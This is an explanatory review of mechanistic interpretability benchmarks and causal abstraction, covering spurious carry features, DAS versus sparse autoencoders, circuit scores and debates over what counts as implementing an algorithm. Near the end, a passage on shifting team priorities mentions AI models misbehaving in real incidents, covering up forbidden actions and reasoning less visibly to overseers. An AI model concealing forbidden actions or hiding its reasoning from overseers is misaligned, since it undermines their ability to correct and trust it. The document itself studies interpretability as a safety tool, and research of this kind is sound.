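The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent. *Parasite Features* acknowledges that causal independence is difficult to define inside a network, but suggests two conditions that should usually be enough. One is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data. The other is that they don't interact in the network's computation, so moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary between outputs on the steering direction.

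Gender and verb number meet the condition about the data, because English verbs don't agree with the subject's gender. The carry feature doesn't meet it, because a carry is supposed to add 10 to the answer, so the case against this feature depends on the maps, the ablation and the false hypotheses. The maps cover only one plane at one layer, and according to the paper, two directions might interact while other parts of the network cancel the effect in ordinary runs.

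The argument in the 2024 reply could also apply here. *Parasite Features* has had little time to attract a response, but Wu and colleagues would presumably describe a canceled effect as a real fact about how the network works. This is correct as a claim about control, because changing the feature reliably changes the answer by 10. But the claim in MIB is that the network computes a carry and uses it to add. That claim depends on what the network does in normal runs, and the evidence suggests that it makes little or no use of this feature in them.

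### What this means for MIB's carry task

Mueller and colleagues wrote that beating the carry baselines would require "genuine progress". Rotation+linear beats the best of them by more than 30 points, but apparently doesn't find a carry that the network uses. MIB would accept this map, and its private test set probably wouldn't expose the problem, since the feature works on sums outside its training data.

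Arad and colleagues asked for further validation mainly because of non-linear featurizers. These results extend the concern to linear ones. MIB could ask entrants for scores on false versions of the carry, such as one that adds 7, and could itself run the ablation on each submitted feature. Neither would require much new data, although the false versions would add training time. *Parasite Features* reports 95 minutes of training per layer on a single A40 GPU.

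The spurious feature doesn't rule out a real carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, stored non-linearly or at another token.

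## Why do methods trained on the score come first, and do other scores agree?

DAS and DBM learn their features by making interchange interventions succeed, and RAVEL and MIB rank methods by how often such interventions succeed. PCA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their features without any information about the concept being tested, such as a carry or a country. The supervised methods therefore start with an advantage, and their lead partly reflects how the benchmarks define success.

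### What held-out data corrects

Testing on new pairs stops a method from scoring well by memorizing its training pairs. Memorization is a real danger here because specifying a 16-dimensional subspace for the answer position on Llama-3.1 takes about 65,000 numbers, and Mueller and colleagues trained the subspace on about 300 pairs. DAS still scored 91% at its best layer on other questions, so it must have found something that holds beyond the training pairs.

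Held-out data doesn't change what the score rewards, however, and new pairs share any confound in the old ones. In the addition task, for example, half of the pairs are random, and the other half are like 17+75 and 11+71, which differ in the carry. If we fix the carry in 17+75 to 0, the causal model outputs 82, which is also the answer to 11+71. A feature that stores the tens digit of the answer therefore passes this trial, just as a feature that stores the carry would.

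On pairs of this kind, DAS seemed to find the carry in Llama-3.1 at the last token in the middle layers, but on random pairs it failed completely. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the feature is probably the answer's tens digit. The published score of 65% for the carry at the best layer is an average over both kinds of pair. Only pairs for which the two explanations predict different answers can reveal the mistake, so testing more sums like 17+75 and 11+71, however many, would not have revealed it.

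### DAS as a skyline

Mueller and colleagues call DAS a "skyline", meaning a high reference point. They find its lead unsurprising because it is the only one of their five methods that learns its features from the causal model. Its score gives an idea of how much an unsupervised method misses. For a city's continent on Gemma-2, the mean IIA over layers is 48 for the full vector, 64 for SAE features and 75 for DAS. The SAE features thus achieve about 60% of DAS's improvement over the full vector.

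A skyline in this sense isn't an upper limit. DAS searches only linear subspaces of a size that the researcher chooses, and its training may miss the best one. (Muratore and Mathis got higher scores from DAS just by training it on more data.)

In principle, DAS should never do worse than a mask of the same size. A mask that selects 16 coordinates or 16 principal components selects a 16-dimensional subspace that DAS could also have learned. If a mask scores higher, it must have used a different number of dimensions, or DAS must have failed to find a good enough subspace or generalized less well.

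### Where DAS leads

MIB reports IIA for 18 combinations of task, variable and network. DAS has the highest mean IIA across layers in all of them except the carry variable on Gemma-2. But at the best layer, another method beats DAS in five of the 18. Two of those five are on science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The table gives the mean IIA for ARC, with the best layer in parentheses.

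| Variable | Network | DAS | DBM | DBM on PCA | DBM on SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token | Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Answer token | Llama-3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Answer position | Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Answer position | Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |

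Four of the five exceptions concern the answer token, and in each the full vector already scores 99 or 100 at its best layer. DBM can reproduce a full-vector swap by selecting every coordinate, and MIB's training doesn't penalize large masks. DAS can't do this, because Mueller and colleagues fixed its feature for the answer token at half the dimensions of the residual stream. This probably explains why DBM reaches 99 on Gemma-2 and DAS only 94. Isolating the variable can add almost nothing to the score at these layers, so losing there is weak evidence about whether a method can isolate one.

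The fifth exception is the carry on Gemma-2, where DBM scores 43 at its best layer and DAS scores 35. Every method is at chance there, so the higher score doesn't mean that DBM found a carry that DAS missed.

The answer position is a better test because a method has to separate it from the answer token. On both question-answering tasks, DAS has or ties for the highest best-layer score for answer position in every network. The margin can be small, as on Llama-3.1 in the table, where masking principal components comes within a point of DAS.

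### Sparse autoencoders and plain coordinates

The SAE scores in MIB also depend on supervision, because DBM selects the features. The three DBM scores differ only in the coordinates DBM chooses from, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether an SAE's coordinates are better for building a known variable.

SAE features don't appear to be better than neurons. *MIB* reports an SAE score and a plain DBM score for 16 combinations, and the SAE's mean over layers is lower in all 16, by about seven points on average. At the best layer, the SAE is ahead in three of the 16, by one point each. The abstract says only that SAE features are "not better than neurons", which is a milder claim than the table supports.

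Part of the gap may come from the SAE's reconstruction error, since MIB adds the base input's error back after the swap. Write $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_c$ for the base and counterfactual vectors and $\mathbf{e}_b$ and $\mathbf{e}_c$ for the parts that the SAE fails to reproduce. Even if DBM selects every SAE feature, the result is

$$(\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{e}_c)+\mathbf{e}_b$$

rather than $\mathbf{h}_c$. If $\mathbf{e}_b$ contains information about the base answer, that information survives the swap. This could be why the SAE reaches only 89 for the answer token on Gemma-2, where the full vector reaches 100. DBM also has far more features to choose among in an SAE, with no more data to learn from. And the results concern two publicly available collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so a better SAE might do better.

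IIA also doesn't measure whether a method finds a small number of features that people can describe, which is the main purpose of SAEs. A mask that selects a thousand coordinates scores as well as one that selects a single feature if both succeed on the same trials. The comparison is evidence that these SAEs don't help someone control a known variable, but it doesn't show whether their features are easier to understand than plain coordinates.

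### Scores for circuits

MIB's other track scores circuits by whether a small part of the network is enough to reproduce the whole network's behavior. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them. To test one, a researcher runs the circuit on the base input and sets everything outside it to the values it takes on a counterfactual input.

Let $m$ be the network's preference for the base answer over the counterfactual answer, measured in logits. The faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ is

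$$f(\mathcal{C})=\frac{m(\mathcal{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything set to counterfactual values. Suppose the preference is 3 in the intact network, −3 with the empty circuit and 1.5 with the proposed circuit. Then $f=4.5/6=0.75$. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ means that doing nothing scores 0, a correction that MIB doesn't make to IIA.

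A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. If $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(\mathcal{C}_k)\big|\,dk$$

The first, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is higher for circuits that strongly favor the correct answer. It can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against that answer. The second, the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD), is 0 if the circuit favors the answer exactly as strongly as the whole network does. A circuit that favors the answer more strongly than the network therefore scores better on CPR but worse on CMD.

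This track compares ways of ranking connections and doesn't include DAS or SAEs, so it can't confirm their order. But it gives another test of whether methods trained on something close to the score come first. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) trains a mask to keep the network's output unchanged, which is close to what CMD measures. On the multiple-choice task with Qwen-2.5, UGS has a CMD of 0.20. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), an untrained method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, does better at 0.08. One version of EAP-IG has the best scores overall.

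Circuits found by swapping in counterfactual values still score better than those found by swapping in averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses counterfactual values. On GPT-2 and indirect object identification, simple edge attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with averages, where lower is better.

The two circuit scores, CPR and CMD, also disagree with each other. In the 2025 competition, one team revised how EAP-IG's ranking is turned into a circuit, partly by dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples. Arad and colleagues report that, on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, CPR improved from 1.05 to 1.22 but CMD worsened from 0.14 to 0.45. They found no clear winner in the competition because the best method depended on the metric.

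### Networks with known circuits

Nobody knows the correct circuit in an ordinary language model, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits, against which a method's output can be checked. The training extends interchange intervention training, introduced in 2022. On these networks, ACDC, which tests connections and removes the unimportant ones, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns masks. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant.

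Here too, a trained method did worse than methods that rank or test connections directly. There is no result for DAS or SAEs because the known circuits consist of whole components, such as attention heads. Testing feature-finding methods would require networks trained to keep each variable in a known subspace, and *InterpBench* leaves that to future work.

Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network for indirect object identification, with six layers and four attention heads per layer. They scored methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5.

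| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Both columns concern the same task, but exact patching comes first in one and far below chance in the other. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the difference. *InterpBench* presents its networks as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on them won't work on state-of-the-art models. The result for exact patching makes that doubtful, because a method can apparently fail on a small network with a planted circuit and still do well, at least by CMD, on a network that learned the task through ordinary training.

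### Language, disentanglement and steering

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts, compares feature-finding methods on linguistic tasks. It scores an intervention by how much it shifts the odds between two continuations. If "is" goes from four times as likely as "are" to half as likely, the odds have changed by a factor of eight. Unlike IIA, this score counts shifts that are too small to change the top answer. DAS came first on CausalGym too, but it was again trained on nearly the same objective as the score. CausalGym's control tasks, in which a method has to produce arbitrary outputs, partly correct for this.

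SAEBench covers only SAEs, so most of its metrics can't rank them against supervised methods. The exception is its version of RAVEL, which again uses multi-task DAS as a skyline.

AxBench (2025) tests steering, which means changing a model's activations to move its output towards a chosen concept. Mueller and colleagues see its results as consistent with their own, since SAEs performed poorly against simple baselines. This agreement is more informative than that between RAVEL and MIB, because steering doesn't require a causal model to predict the output of each swap. However, all these tests begin with a concept or variable that the researcher has already named.

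### Are neurons better than their reputation?

In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately. Cammarata calls this a preliminary audit and a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

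More detailed studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a larger Qwen model, which raised its language-modeling loss by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, another model could also tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

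*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. It contributes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

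MIB and the 2026 studies use the word "neuron" differently, so these findings may not be related to the success of plain coordinates in MIB. Mueller and colleagues use the word for any single number in any hidden vector, and their baseline for most tasks masks coordinates of the residual stream. The 2026 studies use it for the units inside an MLP.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that an active MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. That vector generally has many nonzero coordinates, so an MLP neuron corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. DAS can learn such a direction, but a mask over the stream's coordinates usually can't isolate it. MIB's baseline therefore doesn't test the kind of neuron defended in these studies. Their claims about MLP neurons could be right, and DAS could still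 beat DBM in the residual stream.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison between MLP neurons and SAEs. It found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs, and used the neurons to trace circuits. Like MIB's results, this suggests that SAEs may offer no advantage over the network's own units, though the units and the score differ from MIB's.

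Someone could run DBM on MLP neurons with MIB's data, but a low score would be hard to interpret. A variable in the residual stream may be the sum of contributions from neurons in many layers, so swapping neurons in one layer would change only part of it. A fair test would probably have to mask neurons in several layers at once.

### Finding a named variable and discovering a new one

The benchmarks agree reasonably well that if a researcher already knows which variable to look for and has labeled examples, a method that learns from those labels will usually find a feature that controls the output better than SAE features do. DAS is a sensible first choice for that purpose, and DBM on plain coordinates is a useful comparison that takes little compute. However, the network may not use the feature that DAS finds, as the parasite features show.

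The rankings don't support a similar conclusion about discovery. DAS can look for the carry only after someone has thought of it, and if Gemma-2 adds in some other way, DAS will get a low score that doesn't show how. Yaniv Nikankin and co-authors argued in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of an algorithm, and a search for a carry would not find those heuristics. SAE features and neurons can be examined without a hypothesis, but MIB removes this advantage by giving every method the same causal model and letting DBM pick the features.

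Testing discovery requires cases in which the organizers know the answer and the entrants don't. Shone and Dunlap did something like this in the second part of their study, where neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Organizers could run a stricter test with networks like those in *InterpBench* by planting a variable and giving entrants the network without the causal model.

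## Does this scoring make causal abstraction the standard of a correct explanation?

RAVEL and MIB rank methods, which requires a view of what a method ought to find. In these benchmarks, a method is right about a variable if swapping the feature it identifies for that variable changes the output as the causal model predicts. Whether researchers have adopted this as their test of a correct explanation is a separate question from whether they have good reason to. Those who search networks for known variables mostly use the test, while several large interpretability teams judge their work in other ways. Some developers of the theory behind the test argue that passing it isn't enough for a good explanation.

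### What MIB declares openly

Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". With theirs, they claim that much of mechanistic interpretability aims to locate mechanisms or concepts precisely and to confirm the location by causal tests. For the causal variable track, they name causal abstraction as the framework and define the entrants' task in its terms.

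Researchers disagree about what the basic units of a network are. The track leaves this question open to encourage work on it, and accepts single coordinates, directions, SAE features and non-linear features. Entrants can therefore propose almost any kind of feature, but not another way of deciding whether a feature is the right one.

The standard applies to only half of the benchmark, since the circuit track uses no causal model. But Mueller and colleagues also want people who use interpretability tools to learn the state of the art from the leaderboards. Someone who picks DAS because it ranks first also adopts the criterion used to rank it, perhaps without having read any of the theory. The standard could spread this way without anyone arguing for it.

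### What MIB takes for granted

MIB supplies one causal model for each task and doesn't test it against alternatives, so its leaderboard can't show that a different causal model would do better. The Alpaca study from the first section compared four causal models, and two of them clearly did worse than the others.

For multiple choice, Mueller and colleagues report strong evidence that their causal model, which finds the answer's position and then its letter, is a faithful abstraction of the networks. The scores for the answer position support the claim that the position is available. But they don't show how well a rival causal model would have scored, such as one in which the network carries the color "brown" forward and looks for the letter beside it. Testing that rival would require its own feature and its own test pairs, which MIB doesn't have.

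The supplied models are also based on how a person would solve the task. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a language model's concepts may be unrelated to those people use for the same task. This is a serious possibility for school addition.

A low score is ambiguous for the same reason. Mueller and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2 may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly. They also note that Gemma-2 reads each digit as a separate token, while Llama-3.1 reads a whole number as one, which probably explains some of the difference between the two networks. Whatever the cause, the leaderboard gives the method a low score. If Gemma-2 has no carry variable, a faithful method should stay at chance, and a method that scores higher has found something spurious, so the ranking would favor the worse method.

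### Shared software and shared authors

Interchange interventions used to require custom code for each network. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source library that runs them on models built in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. The researcher writes a short configuration that specifies which part of the network to change and how. The change can be fixed, such as copying in a recorded value, or it can have trainable parameters, which methods like DAS need. The paper demonstrates the library with two analyses, one that uses causal abstraction and one that locates where a model stores a piece of knowledge.

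Researchers tend to run tests that are easy to run, so a library like this could make causal abstraction the default standard. That is a guess, though, and the library's developers also intend it for editing models, steering them and studying their robustness, none of which requires a causal model of the task.

Atticus Geiger worked on the theory of causal abstraction, DAS, pyvene, RAVEL and MIB, and Zhengxuan Wu and Jing Huang worked on several of these. RAVEL and MIB's agreement on how to judge a feature is therefore not independent evidence that the test is right. But the test has spread beyond this group. Other researchers wrote most of the 2026 papers that report new scores on MIB's tasks, and even critics of the test use IIA to show that their spurious features pass it.

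### Teams that judge their work differently

In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the new aim as solving problems that matter for AI going well, and measuring progress by empirical feedback. Neel Nanda's first example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated. The talk's summary refers to testable proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety problem on today's models. A method succeeds on such a task by helping with the problem, even if no one can write down the algorithm the network follows.

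Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favors work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

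It would be hard to use IIA to score an explanation of why a model covered up a forbidden action, because an investigator who doesn't yet know the reason has no causal model from which to predict the model's output after each swap. Late in the work, the investigator might form a hypothesis and test it by intervening, but the hypothesis would probably cover only a small part of what the model did.

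Both teams moved away from trying to explain mechanisms completely in general, so neither announcement was a judgment on causal abstraction in particular. Anthropic's earlier program focused on components such as SAE features, without a hypothesized algorithm to check them against. Causal abstraction is thus the working standard for claims that a network represents a named variable, but it has never been the standard for the whole field.

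### What it takes to implement a computation

Whether causal abstraction deserves to be the standard depends on what it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements a computation if the computation is an abstraction of the system "under translation". A translation is a change of variables that loses no information, such as a featurizer. After the translation, one groups the low-level variables and ignores some of their details, and the groups must behave like the algorithm's variables.

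The condition is the exact abstraction from the first section, applied after the translation, so it covers interventions as well as ordinary runs. MIB checks less because it scores one variable at a time, so even a perfect score doesn't cover swaps of several variables at once.

The answer depends largely on which translations are allowed. DAS allows only rotations. Geiger and colleagues' definition does not specify which translations are allowed, and they give an example that shows why this matters.

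The task is again to say whether two pairs of objects, here two shapes and two faces, both match or both differ. The natural algorithm sets $B_1$ to 1 if the shapes match and $B_2$ to 1 if the faces match, and it answers yes if $B_1$ equals $B_2$. A second circuit has a variable $D_1$ that also records whether the shapes match. Its other variable, $D_2$, depends directly on all four objects and is 1 if the correct answer is yes. The circuit outputs $D_2$.

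In the second circuit, the faces match exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, so a translation can define $B_2$ by that comparison even though no single variable records whether the faces match. Suppose both pairs match in the base input and only the faces match in the counterfactual input. Then $(D_1,D_2)$ is $(1,1)$ in the base and $(0,0)$ in the counterfactual, which translate to $(B_1,B_2)=(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. Swapping the counterfactual value of $B_1$ into the base gives $(B_1,B_2)=(0,1)$, which translates back to $(D_1,D_2)=(0,0)$. The circuit then outputs no, as the natural algorithm predicts.

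The trial succeeds, as do all the others. But the intervention was supposed to change only the judgment about the shapes, and it also had to change $D_2$. Swapping $D_1$ alone, without the translation, would have left the answer at yes. If such translations are admissible, the second circuit follows the natural algorithm by the definition above, though many people would say it doesn't.

### Rocks and automata

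Geiger and colleagues developed this account partly in response to an older problem. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that implementation is trivial if a system implements a computation whenever someone can map the system's states onto the computation's states in the right order. For example, an automaton, which is a simple abstract machine, might go from state A to state B and back to A. A rock is in a slightly different physical condition at every moment, so one can label its condition at noon A, a minute later B, and a minute after that A again. By this definition, the rock implements the automaton, and with different labels it implements any other automaton that runs for three steps.

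David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping has to preserve more structure. He divided the state of a computation into several components and required each one to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. The parts also have to affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. The labels on the rock fail this test because they don't determine what the rock would have done if it had started in another state.

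Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement testable, and researchers can test it much more thoroughly on a neural network than on a brain. But the theorem on unrestricted featurizers raises the triviality problem again. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because its contrived mappings also satisfy the causal requirements.

Geiger and colleagues consider excluding contrived mappings either by requiring that the parts of the system be natural in some deep sense or by starting from an independent theory of what the parts represent. Both approaches would need support from outside the view of explanation that motivates the test. On that view, explaining something means knowing what would happen if things were different and how to change the outcome, and a contrived featurizer provides this knowledge. Geiger and colleagues therefore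 accept that even a contrived mapping establishes implementation in a minimal sense.

### The appeal to prediction

They demand that a good explanation also predict, because researchers rarely want to explain only one fixed behavior of one fixed network, and a task such as "recognize sameness" has no complete list of inputs. If a researcher did want to explain only one such behavior, they write, it would be hard to ask for more than causal abstraction provides.

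The two circuits above show what this adds when arrows replace the faces. A child who uses the natural algorithm only needs to judge whether two arrows point the same way. A child whose mind worked like the second circuit would have no separate judgment about the second pair to reuse. The natural algorithm is an abstraction of how both children do the original task, but it predicts only the first child's behavior with arrows.

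Geiger and colleagues add that people look for short, general algorithms, and that learning systems also seem to tend toward them. They cite evidence that networks begin to generalize at about the time an algorithmic structure replaces memorized answers in their hidden layers. An algorithm that is really in the network should therefore be a good guide to the network's behavior on new inputs. For this to work, they say, the algorithm's variables need vehicles that are "native to how the system works".

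This appeal shifts the problem to deciding which features are "native", and the only test for that is whether a feature predicts well. Prediction also comes in degrees, so a feature could carry over to arrows but fail after further training. Still, the proposal gives researchers something definite to do, unlike an appeal to naturalness.

The benchmarks are distinct from the theory. MIB's private test sets require some generalization, but MIB doesn't test whether a feature still works on a variant of the task or after the network has been trained further. By the argument of Geiger and colleagues, two of whom also work on either the theory or the benchmark, a MIB score measures implementation in the minimal sense with a modest amount of generalization, and doesn't establish whether the feature explains anything.

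### Many perfect explanations

Even a perfect IIA doesn't single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and co-authors trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. The simplest task was exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm computes it as "A or B, but not both", and another computes it as "A without B, or B without A", using different intermediate steps.

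The researchers took two XOR algorithms and a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, and tried every way of assigning the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm, counting only assignments that they couldn't extend to cover more of the neurons' values. They repeated the search with more algorithms and networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one.

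Starting from circuits didn't remove the ambiguity. The same three-neuron network contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and each had on average about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000. These figures don't involve IIA, so the ambiguity isn't unique to it.

The counts overstate the problem. Many of the assignments place the same algorithm in different neurons, which may mean only that the same information is available in several places. It is more troubling that two different algorithms both pass, but even these results are compatible. One perfect score shows that swapping certain neurons has the same effect as changing the value of "A or B", and the other shows that a different swap has the same effect as changing "A without B". They conflict only if someone concludes that the network computes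 XOR in one of these ways rather than the other, and IIA doesn't support that conclusion.

Prediction can't directly decide between the algorithms either, because XOR has only four possible inputs and the network has seen them all. This is the rare case of one fixed behavior in one fixed network, where Geiger and colleagues would require only abstraction, so they would presumably accept all 159. To choose between the algorithms, a researcher would have to give the network something new to learn.

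One result suggests this might work. When Méloux and co-authors trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of perfect explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language model performs far more tasks, which should reduce the number further, but it is also far larger, which should increase it. Nobody can enumerate the candidates in a network of that size. The closest attempt found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

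They doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, since a good explanation shouldn't rank below another just because it has one more node. A stricter form of causal abstraction might do better. In their view, IIA doesn't fully implement the theory, which requires an account of every low-level state, including those that the explanation leaves out. The definition in the essay by Geiger and colleagues is looser, and in the essay's worked example, a whole layer of four neurons corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. So there isn't yet an agreed stricter test.

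### What counts as setting a variable?

Setting the carry to 0 is a defined operation in a causal model, but in a network a researcher overwrites some coordinates and needs a reason to call this "setting the carry to 0". In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) study this link between actions and interventions for causal models in general, and call it an interpretation. They call a model interventionally valid if it correctly predicts the effect of every action that the interpretation counts as an intervention.

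They begin with an invented conversation. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B, and A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. When he finds an action that sets B and leaves A alone, she takes this as confirmation. Her prediction could never have failed, because she accepted an action as the right intervention only if it had the predicted result.

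Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this trap is hard to avoid. They list four requirements that an interpretation might reasonably meet:

- If an action has the same effect as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- An action doesn't count as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
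- An action that creates dependencies absent from the model's graph doesn't count as an intervention.

Any interpretation that meets all four conditions is the same as Sofia's, except for actions that change nothing. Every causal model that fits the undisturbed data is then valid, and no experiment can refute it.

The argument applies to interpretability if we treat the alignment as the interpretation. DAS searches for a rotation whose swaps have the effects that the causal model predicts, and the researcher then calls those swaps interventions on the carry. This is Sofia's procedure during training, but afterwards the rotation is fixed and has to work on new pairs, so the causal model can still fail. How likely that is depends on how flexible the featurizer is. By the theorem on unrestricted featurizers, if there are no restrictions, there is always some featurizer whose swaps have the predicted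 effects.

One solution is to drop the first requirement and accept that a swap may have exactly the same effects as setting the carry without actually setting it. The carry feature that *Parasite Features* found in Llama-3.1 would be an example. The researcher then needs another reason to accept or reject a swap. Jørgensen and colleagues consider counting only the simplest action that achieves an effect, which is similar to preferring linear featurizers. They stress that the measure of simplicity has to come from outside the causal model. In one of their examples, the same model is valid under one measure and invalid under another.

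Some variables have no single, well-defined intervention. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. In the paper's stylized numbers, raising LDL by 1 raises a heart-disease score by 2, while raising HDL by 1 lowers the score by 1. A model that relates the score only to total cholesterol, fitted to data collected without intervening, predicts a rise of 0.5 in both cases. Both predictions are wrong because the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind is raised. A feature in a network could combine two quantities in the same way. IIA averages over all the counterfactual inputs that set the carry to 0, so a researcher couldn't tell from the score alone that the effect depends on which input was used.

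Even a formal proof of abstraction doesn't settle what an experiment should show. Suppose a system picks a number from 1 to 4 at random, and an experimenter can only set the whole number. Under one established definition, a model with two independent random bits that together encode the number is an abstraction of this system. Setting the number to 1 makes both bits 0. An observer interested in the second bit could regard this as setting that bit and would expect the first to stay random, but it becomes 0 too. The low-level model is valid for all its interventions, but the abstraction isn't if this action counts as setting the second bit. When a prediction fails like this, either the model or the interpretation may be wrong, and the failure doesn't show which. The low carry scores in MIB leave researchers with the same uncertainty.

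### Sufficient, necessary or one virtue among several

Someone who only wants to control a network can treat agreement under intervention as sufficient, whether or not the network ordinarily uses the feature. Méloux and co-authors read the dispute over DAS and "interpretability illusions" this way. On their reading, the two sides partly wanted different things from an explanation, and defenders of DAS could answer that the features still allowed prediction and manipulation. Geiger and colleagues also treat agreement as sufficient for implementation. But if we treated it as sufficient for explaining how a network reaches its ordinary answers, we would have to accept both XOR algorithms and the spurious carry.

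Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement it. They also write that researchers choose the candidate algorithms ad hoc. This view is more cautious, but it still depends on which featurizers are allowed to translate between the network and the algorithm. Unrestricted featurizers let almost any algorithm meet the condition, while requiring linear ones may exclude an algorithm that the network does follow.

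Sun and Toneva's own proposal is to test whether two networks share an algorithm without naming it. The test checks whether the networks' hidden vectors are about as similar as those of networks known to work the same way. To evaluate it, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, four that sort the list and two that count. They produced 100 networks for each procedure. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with the same procedure had high similarity scores. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

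This would be a useful check on explanations that IIA can't separate, but it isn't independent of causal abstraction. Sun and Toneva use a version of the same theory to define an interpretation. They also made the 600 networks with the technique from *InterpBench*, which relies on interchange interventions, so their test of the alternative uses the older standard to determine which networks count as alike.

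The remaining position is that agreement under intervention is one virtue among several. Méloux and co-authors point to a framework from cognitive neuroscience in which an explanation is trusted when it passes many different tests. Geiger and colleagues take a similar position, since they ask for prediction as well as abstraction. This position is the most defensible of the three for claims about how a network works, because other tests can catch most of the known failures of IIA. For example, removing the spurious carry feature from Llama-3.1 barely affected the model's addition.

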